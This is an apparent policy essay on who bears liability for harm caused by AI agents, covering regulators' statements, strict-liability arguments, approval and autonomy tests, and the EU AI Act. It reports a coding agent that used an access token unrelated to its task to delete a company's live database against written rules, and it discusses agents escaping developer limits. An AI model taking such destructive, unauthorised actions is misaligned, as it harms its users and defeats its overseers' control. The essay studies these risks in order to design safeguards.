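Four UK regulators, responsible for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, hold that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility. On October 30, 2026, they published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) introduces the statement. On November 16 the regulators also wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that bring these agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

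The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions rather than only give information. Firms have to identify which of these activities need authorization, and a product that doesn't need it at launch may need it as the product changes.

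The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also holds that an AI's autonomy doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility. But a firm can be responsible to a regulator without being liable to a customer. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's main statute, so getting any money back may depend on the agency taking up the case. The principle also doesn't settle which firm is responsible when one company built the model, another built the agent and a third executed the trade.

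In October 2026, American health care provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an interest in the outcome because it would shift some of the risk away from their members. But a clinic usually can't examine a model's training or run a large trial of it, so their argument is strong for errors that come from the model itself. The FDA can require evidence from developers, but courts mostly decide who pays damages. Providers who also want protection from lawsuits will need help from courts or legislators, especially where a developer can limit its liability by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

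A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). This would fit Alice's case closely, because neither she nor Y intended the break-in and all the victims were third parties. It would apparently not help Alice if the agent had wasted her own money, so disputes between users and companies would still depend largely on their contracts.

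Some makers of autonomous diagnostic systems have accepted liability without a law requiring it. IDx, which made the eye test IDx-DR, took out malpractice insurance, and its successor accepts liability for the software by contract. The American Medical Association holds as policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses, and must accept it.

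IDx had a narrow product and a trial that measured its errors, so an insurer could estimate how many claims to expect. No comparable error rate exists for a general agent that books flights, trades shares and deletes files. If companies are free to choose, users of such agents will probably get terms closer to Robinhood's, which make customers responsible for what their outside agents do.

### The case against strict liability for developers

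Herbosch proposes that developers should in principle be strictly liable for the harm their AI agents cause. The argument is strongest for bystanders. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car couldn't have chosen a better system or supervised this one, so leaving the cyclist with the loss doesn't make anyone more careful. A developer that had to pay would have a reason to improve the system, warn deployers about its weaknesses and make its decisions easier to check. This remains true even after the system becomes safer than a human, because the developer may still have ways to prevent more accidents at a reasonable cost.

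One objection is that deployers and users decide what an agent can reach. Suppose a company lets a coding agent delete files from its only customer database and keeps no backup. The developer didn't choose those permissions and may not have known about them. The company could have prevented the loss in a few minutes by giving the agent read-only access. If the developer always had to pay, the company would have less reason to take such precautions.

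Herbosch accepts much of this. Developers would not be strictly liable for harm from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice, and a deployer's responsibility would increase with its knowledge of the system. But it is hard to decide when a choice is informed. A deployer learns almost nothing from a warning that "agents may take unexpected actions", whereas a measured rate of disobeyed instructions would help it decide which permissions are safe. A bystander shouldn't have to settle this before being compensated. Herbosch would let outside victims claim against both the developer and the deployer, and each one's share of liability would depend on what it knew and could do.

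Developers also differ in how much control they keep. As IMDA notes, a developer that provides its model through its own servers can cut off a customer, but one that releases the model for anyone to download can't. A rule could therefore be reasonable for the first developer but impossible for the second to follow unless it stopped releasing models this way.

The other main objection is that strict liability could make a safer system more expensive than a more dangerous human. In an invented example, doctors who renew 100,000 prescriptions cause 10 serious injuries, software that renews the same number causes 4, and each injury costs $500,000. The doctors pay only when they were negligent, say in 2 of the 10 cases, which comes to $1 million, or $10 per prescription. Under strict liability, the software's developer pays for all 4 injuries, which comes to $2 million, or $20 per prescription,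 even though the software caused 6 fewer injuries.

The developer may still win customers if the software saves more than $10 of a doctor's time per prescription, so strict liability won't always keep safer systems off the market. It is more likely to do so when the savings are small or when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. For example, a buyer may not pay extra for a self-driving car that is safer for cyclists. For such cases, Herbosch suggests spreading part of the cost across society through mandatory insurance or public subsidies. Victims would still receive compensation, which they wouldn't under a rule that excused safer-than-human systems from liability.

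### Duties before anything goes wrong

Under any of these liability rules, courts step in only after someone has suffered a loss. A discretionary manager owes duties to the client from the first day. In a pension plan, only a firm that accepts such duties in writing can take over the committee's liability for investment decisions.

An AI agent can fail its user without anything that looks like an accident. Suppose an agent with a standing mandate to book travel chooses airlines that pay its developer a commission, and each ticket costs $40 more than it should. The software works as designed and nobody is injured. The traveler probably won't notice, and few people would sue over $40 if they did. Kolt points out that AI agents may fail to act in their users' interests even if they pursue no interests of their own, because the companies that make them want to make money. A discretionary manager's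 duty of loyalty would rule out this kind of hidden commission.

Suppose a household lets its AI agent spend and invest up to $2,000 a month, then loses its main income. The agent keeps buying shares as instructed while the family runs out of cash. It would be difficult to claim negligence, because the agent stayed within its limits, or product liability, because nothing malfunctioned. A human manager's duty to keep the client's information up to date would cover this. If the agent's provider had the same duty, it would have to ask the family about such changes or design the agent to detect that the salary had stopped arriving.

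## Applying the medical and financial tests to AI agents

Before the law can put a human manager's duties on the company behind an AI agent, it needs a way to tell when the agent has taken over the decisions. Medicine and finance offer five tests:

- **Independent review:** can the person check the basis for what the agent proposes in the time available?
- **Client action:** must the client act before each transaction?
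- **Discretion:** has the client given someone authority to choose transactions without asking?
- **Control in fact:** who really made the decisions, whatever the paperwork says?
- **Severity:** how much harm could an error do, given how far the agent can go before a person steps in?

The independent review test comes from US medical device law, and the client action test comes from EU guidance on automated trading. Discretion and control in fact come from US investment law. The severity test is adapted from the risk grids that medical device regulators use.

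### Three agents and five tests

The household's agent can propose payments and trades, wait for approval of each one, or act under a standing mandate of up to $2,000 a month. A coding agent can run commands with or without approval for each one. An insurer's AI agent drafts refusals of health claims, and a doctor at the insurer signs one every 1.2 seconds, the pace ProPublica described at Cigna. The medical and financial tests were not written for agents like these, so the results below are one reasonable reading, not settled law.

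| Arrangement | Can the reviewer check in time? | Must a person act first? | Has anyone granted discretion? | Who controls the decisions in fact? | How severe is an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent proposes | Bills yes, complex investments often not | Yes | No | The household, unless it copies every proposal unread | Usually one payment or trade |
| Household approves each action | The same, if it takes the time | Yes | No | The household, or the agent if approvals are too fast | Usually one payment or trade |
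| Household gives a mandate | No | No | Yes | The agent | Up to $2,000 a month |
| Programmer approves each command | Only if the request shows what the command will do | Yes | No | Probably the programmer | Up to everything the agent can reach |
| Coding agent runs without approval | No | No | Yes, often without clear limits | The agent for each command, perhaps the programmer for the project | The same, with more errors before anyone looks |
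| Doctor signs the agent's refusals | Not in 1.2 seconds | Yes | No | The agent | A patient may go without treatment |

Under the tests, the household generally decides when its agent only proposes. A literal reading of the medical test would give a different result, because Congress exempted only advice to professionals. That restriction makes sense for a leveraged fund but not for the roofer's invoice, because the household knows whether it hired a roofer, while an accountant would have to ask. The same agent can therefore pass the review test for bills and fail it for investments.

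None of the tests distinguishes typing in a payment from pressing a button to approve it. Typing forces people to look at the payee and the amount, so they may well catch more fraudulent invoices that way. A regulator could find out whether they do only by measuring how many errors people catch with each method.

A household that approves forty trades in a minute satisfies the client action test for each one, but it fails the review test because it has only 1.5 seconds per trade. An experienced investor who could have refused the trades probably keeps control in fact under *Follansbee*, while someone in Mrs. Hecht's position doesn't.

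Under the mandate, every test of who decides indicates that the agent does, but the limit keeps severity modest. The agent's discretion also varies by task, from almost none when it pays the electricity bill to nearly complete when it invests what is left over.

Even an expert can be in control of a coding agent and still fail to catch a harmful command. A programmer knows enough to refuse a bad command, so a court following *Follansbee* would probably find that the programmer is in control. But expertise doesn't help if the approval request hides what the command will do. Even when the danger was plain, most of Anthropic's professional testers let the command run.

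The tests conflict most over the insurance agent. A doctor acts before every refusal and nobody has formally given the agent any discretion, so the doctor decides on paper, but in practice the agent does. The client action test also has a deeper problem here, because the doctor approves the refusal but the loss falls on the patient, who did not approve it. By contrast, an investor who approves a trade bears the loss themselves, which is a reason to hold them to their approval.

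Severity tests that depend on a list of uses can miss this agent too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that prices a person's health insurance as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but not software that decides whether a claim is valid. The Commission acknowledges that the decision on a claim may affect how people benefit from their insurance. A refused claim could matter more than the price of insurance to a patient who needs an operation.

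### Plans, batches and other agents

An agent often shows its user a plan before it starts work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The user may edit the plan directly or ask the agent to revise it. A more autonomous agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for a response.

Approving a plan looks like agreeing to a mandate under ESMA's approach, unless the plan specifies every transaction. But Claude Code's users refuse plans far more often than single requests, which suggests that people examine plans more closely. A strict client action test would therefore give more weight to approvals of individual actions, even though people seem to examine those less.

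One solution is to treat approval of a plan as covering only the steps the plan describes. Suppose the plan is to copy a company's customer records to a new server, compare the copies with the originals, and then delete the originals. The user has approved the deletion only if the copies match. If the agent finds 300 records missing and deletes the originals anyway, it acts without approval. The software that checks each step against the plan should be separate from the agent, because an agent that misreads its plan may also misjudge whether it has departed from it.

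Approving a batch of actions together can be better than approving each one separately. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that operations that look safe individually can combine to cause harm. Someone who sees the operations together has a better chance of noticing this. The cloud provider Railway lets customers collect changes to their systems, compare them with the current setup and discard any they don't want before the rest take effect (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

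A programmer who spends five minutes on 12 related changes has 25 seconds for each and can see how they fit together. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds has a fifth of a second for each, and the refusals concern different patients. Both press one button, so the two cases get the same result under the client action test but different results under the review test.

Agents can also approve each other's work. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. Suppose the household's agent asks an airline's agent to change a flight, and the airline's agent requests approval for a $600 fee. The household's agent approves it under the mandate. The airline has a customer's approval on record, but the last human decision was to set up the mandate. Under the client action test, only that decision should count.

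Approval by another AI system may still prevent more harm than approval by a person. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. This result is good evidence about the safety of the whole system, but an automated check doesn't show that the user chose to accept the risk, so it shouldn't shift liability to the user.

People can review a reversible action afterwards. Railway, for example, now keeps deleted data for 48 hours. This makes errors less severe, but only if someone notices them in time. If errors happen evenly through the week and the owner checks every Sunday evening, only those from the last two days, about 2 in 7, are still reversible. A seven-day window would cover the rest, as would an alert that the owner reads promptly. Neither would help with an action that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential document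 to the wrong person.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

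The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know the token could also delete data. The volume held the live database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

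The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

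Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replied that customers could create narrower tokens, but that the process didn't make this option obvious. Both companies agree that this token gave far more access than its purpose required. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the older route the agent used didn't. Railway has since added the same 48-hour undo period to that route.

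When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The list may not reflect what caused the deletion, but the written rules did fail to stop the agent.

Nobody reviewed the deletion or acted before it, and the agent in fact made the decision. Only the discretion test gives a different result, because nobody had authorized the agent to delete anything. If a provider's duties depended on the authority the user had granted, the provider would escape those duties when its agent exceeded that authority and did the most damage.

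The boundary should therefore depend on what an agent can do without approval. By that standard, PocketOS's agent could execute deletions on the live database as soon as it could read the file containing the token, although nobody at the company knew. Crane similarly concludes that the instructions in an agent's prompt are only advice, so a confirmation step has to be somewhere the agent can't complete it by itself, such as in the cloud provider's system.

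### Grading agents by their autonomy

Researchers have also proposed grading agents by level instead of drawing one line. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, borrows from British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind the technology when the car drives itself. The brief sorts AI agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what they can reach. Users would carry most of the liability at levels 1 to 3, and more would move to developers at levels 4 and 5. Strict liability might suit level 5.

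Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for agents that companies build for their own use, with stricter controls at higher levels. Mitchell and colleagues base theirs on how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code.

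The same agent can end up at very different levels. These placements are plausible, not official:

| Agent | Interface | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent with approval for each action | 3 or 4 | 1 for its approvals, 3 for its planning | Multi-step agent |
| Household agent with a mandate | 4 | 4, if it asks before exceeding the limit | Multi-step agent |
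| Coding agent without approvals | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | Fully autonomous, if its code can exceed preset limits |
| Insurance agent whose refusals a doctor signs | 1 or 2 | 1 for its approvals | One of the lower levels |

Gradings of AI agents can even use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several gradings, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and helps only when someone asks. In Feng and colleagues' grading, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads the work. A law that referred to "level 3 agents" would have to specify which grading it used.

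The bigger weakness is that all of these gradings describe how an agent is built, not how people use it. The insurance agent gets a low level because a doctor signs every refusal, whether or not the doctor reviews the case first. Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question, and they point out that an agent needing only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

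They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. That would be a useful warning to a company like PocketOS, where one forgotten token changed what the agent could do. But companies would have to know what is in the environment, which PocketOS did not.

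### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if its task is limited in one of these ways:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves work that a person has already completed.
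- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment.

The developer decides whether its system qualifies. A system that profiles people never does.

The European Commission interprets preparation narrowly in its draft guidelines. Software can give an official the laws relevant to a benefits application and still count as preparatory, but not if it recommends a result, even when the official makes the decision. Ranking the evidence by usefulness also goes beyond a narrow procedural task. American device law is more lenient toward software that ranks treatments.

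A developer also can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person who approves the output. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. For example, software that flags waiting emergency calls that may be life-threatening is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. This approach gives developers no credit for nominal review, but also almost none for real review.

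The draft treats several AI agents working toward one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a developer can't split a loan decision into small tasks and exempt each one. If a company presents a general-purpose product, including an agent, as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the product as intended for those uses too. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise.

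The household's agent could therefore be high-risk because its maker never ruled out uses such as screening job applicants. A coding agent sold only for ordinary business software probably wouldn't be high-risk, even if it could delete a company's live database. The draft isn't binding, and the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

### A combined test

No regulator has adopted the following combination. It is an analysis of how the existing tests could work together:

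1. **Client action draws the first boundary.** If an action can take effect without a person approving it, the agent is executing. An instruction to ask first doesn't count unless something outside the model enforces it.
2. **Independent review determines whether an approval counts.** The person needs the information, time and skill to judge the action, and the power to refuse it. Otherwise, the action still counts as execution.
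3. **Control in fact corrects the classification afterwards.** If records show that someone approved nearly everything faster than they could read it, a court or regulator can treat the agent as having made the decisions.
4. **Severity determines how strict the duties are**, whichever side of the boundary the agent is on.

The discretion test no longer helps draw the boundary, because it would miss actions like the PocketOS deletion. The terms of a mandate still matter when a user and a provider dispute what the user authorized.

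Under the combined test, the household decides when the agent only proposes an action, or when someone reads the roofer's invoice before approving it. If someone approves forty trades in a minute, the agent counts as executing them. It also counts as executing everything it does under the mandate, although the $2,000 limit keeps the duties light. The coding agent executes whenever it runs without approval, or when the approval request hides what a command will do. The insurance agent also executes, and its duties are strict because patients may go without care.

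A company would need to know before launch whether its users' approvals will count. It could test this by planting errors among the actions that typical users review at their normal pace. Suppose they catch 60 of 100 fraudulent payments but only 5 of 100 dangerous commands. The company could not rely on approvals for commands, but it could rely on them for payments unless its records later showed that real users were less careful. Any pass mark would be a judgment call, but a regulator could set a higher one where errors are more severe.

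This rule could reward careless users. Someone who clicks through every request might later argue that the approvals didn't count and that the provider should pay. *Follansbee* suggests that a user who could have refused should bear some of the loss. The provider's share should be larger if it sent more requests than anyone could read, or if it could see approvals arriving every two seconds and did nothing. The insurer's doctor can't blame the patient in the same way, because the patient had no chance to be careful.

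Some companies might respond by removing approval steps altogether. That could be an improvement if they replaced careless human approvals with automated checks that catch far more errors. The companies would then take on the duties of execution.

### What each side would owe

The duties might look like this:

| | A person really reviews each action | The agent executes |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Measure how many planted errors typical reviewers catch | Measure how often the agent makes mistakes and exceeds its limits, for each type of action |
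| **Monitoring** | Look for rushed approvals and reviewers who never refuse | Check outcomes, and stop the agent automatically when it behaves unusually |
| **Records** | What the reviewer saw, how long they had and what they decided | The user's instructions, the agent's access, and every action it took |
| **Insurance** | The reviewer's usual professional or business insurance | Insurance that pays victims first and recovers the money from the responsible company |
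| **Liability** | The reviewer answers for errors they could have caught, and the developer for defects and weaknesses it hid | The provider answers for the agent's errors, without proof of carelessness where severity is high. Users answer for risks they knowingly created |

Interface suggests an insurance arrangement for AI agents similar to the one in Britain's rules for self-driving cars. It also recommends logs of what agents do, labels that identify their actions, and formal testing before companies deploy the more autonomous ones. It warns against protecting users completely from liability, since they might then deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

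At low severity, most of these duties could be simple. For the household's mandate, a spending limit, a readable log and a promise to refund certain errors might be enough. If 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong and the average loss is $300, refunds would cost an average of 30 cents per payment, or $6 a month for an agent that makes 20 payments a month. These numbers are invented, but a provider could measure the real ones.

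Suppose one in a million of a coding agent's commands destroys data worth $500,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per command, or $100 a day for an agent that runs 200 commands a day. If an undo window saves the data in 95% of cases, the expected loss falls to $5 a day. An insurer that understood this would require the undo window and would charge more to a customer who kept the only copy of a database where the agent could destroy it.

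Testing by the developer alone isn't enough when an agent could make severe errors that nobody can undo. An outside body should examine the evidence before release, as the FDA does for an insulin controller. It should also approve the agent only for particular types of action, so that an agent allowed to draft changes to a hospital's drug orders would need separate approval to send them.

### Simpler rules

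A simpler rule would always hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for it, whether it advises or acts. The UK regulators' joint statement supports this principle, as does Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission. At an event in September, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he argued that when companies had said an AI system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what someone had told it to do.

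Brinsa, a consultant, points out that PocketOS complicates this account because its agent broke written rules. But the agent never exceeded the access people had given it, so they could still have prevented the loss. The best argument for leaving the law unchanged is that deployers control credentials and backups, and a rule that always holds them responsible gives them a strong reason to secure both. Under such a rule, companies also gain nothing by adding a meaningless approval button.

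But PocketOS was both the deployer and the first victim. Holding it responsible to its customers wouldn't give the makers of the coding agent or the cloud service much reason to change their products, although Railway later fixed part of the cause. The rule works even less well when a consumer connects a general-purpose agent to a brokerage account, because the consumer may count as the deployer despite being the least able to test the agent. The rule also doesn't specify what a responsible deployer should do beforehand, but the combined test could add those duties without contradicting it.

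Another option is to regulate by the severity of harm alone, which is close to the EU's approach. Wrongly refusing a loan hurts the applicant equally whether or not a bank employee clicked to approve the decision, and a regulator wouldn't have to find out how long the employee spent reading. But more errors can accumulate when no one reviews each action. A household that approves each payment might pay one fraudulent $900 invoice before getting suspicious. Under the mandate, the agent could pay the same fraudster every month, and a household that checked its account quarterly would lose $2,700.

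Rules based on severity alone also give developers less reason to let people control their agents. Interface argues that if the law ignores autonomy, a company gains nothing by building tools that let people intervene. Severity also doesn't determine who should pay. A programmer who read and approved a dangerous command has a weaker claim against the provider than one who never saw it, even if the command deletes the same database in both cases.

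Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, go further and argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Small errors can cascade through many steps, attackers can hijack an agent that has access to private data, and an agent that can write new code may get around the limits its developers set. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

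They support this with a 1980 false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The example is powerful because human review is worth most when an error could be catastrophic and irreversible and people have independent information to check. A programmer reviewing the fiftieth command of the afternoon has less motivation to check it and no independent source to check it against.

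Their claim that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is harder to defend. Feng and colleagues say it could be justified in two situations: when people's interventions make the results worse, and when the agent works in a closed environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside. The experiments with doctors suggest that the first does happen. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases by themselves, but by the autumn of 2026, Robinhood's customers could let agents trade without asking them first.

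The case for a ban depends largely on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test system has constraints, and banning it would prevent useful work for little gain in safety. PocketOS thought its agent had constraints too, but they were mostly instructions in a prompt. An off-switch would hardly have helped, since the deletion took nine seconds. The case for a ban is strongest when an agent can write its own tools, reach unlisted systems and cause irreversible harm. The combined test might keep such an agent off the market even without a ban, because its provider couldn't test what it might do and an insurer couldn't estimate the largest possible loss.
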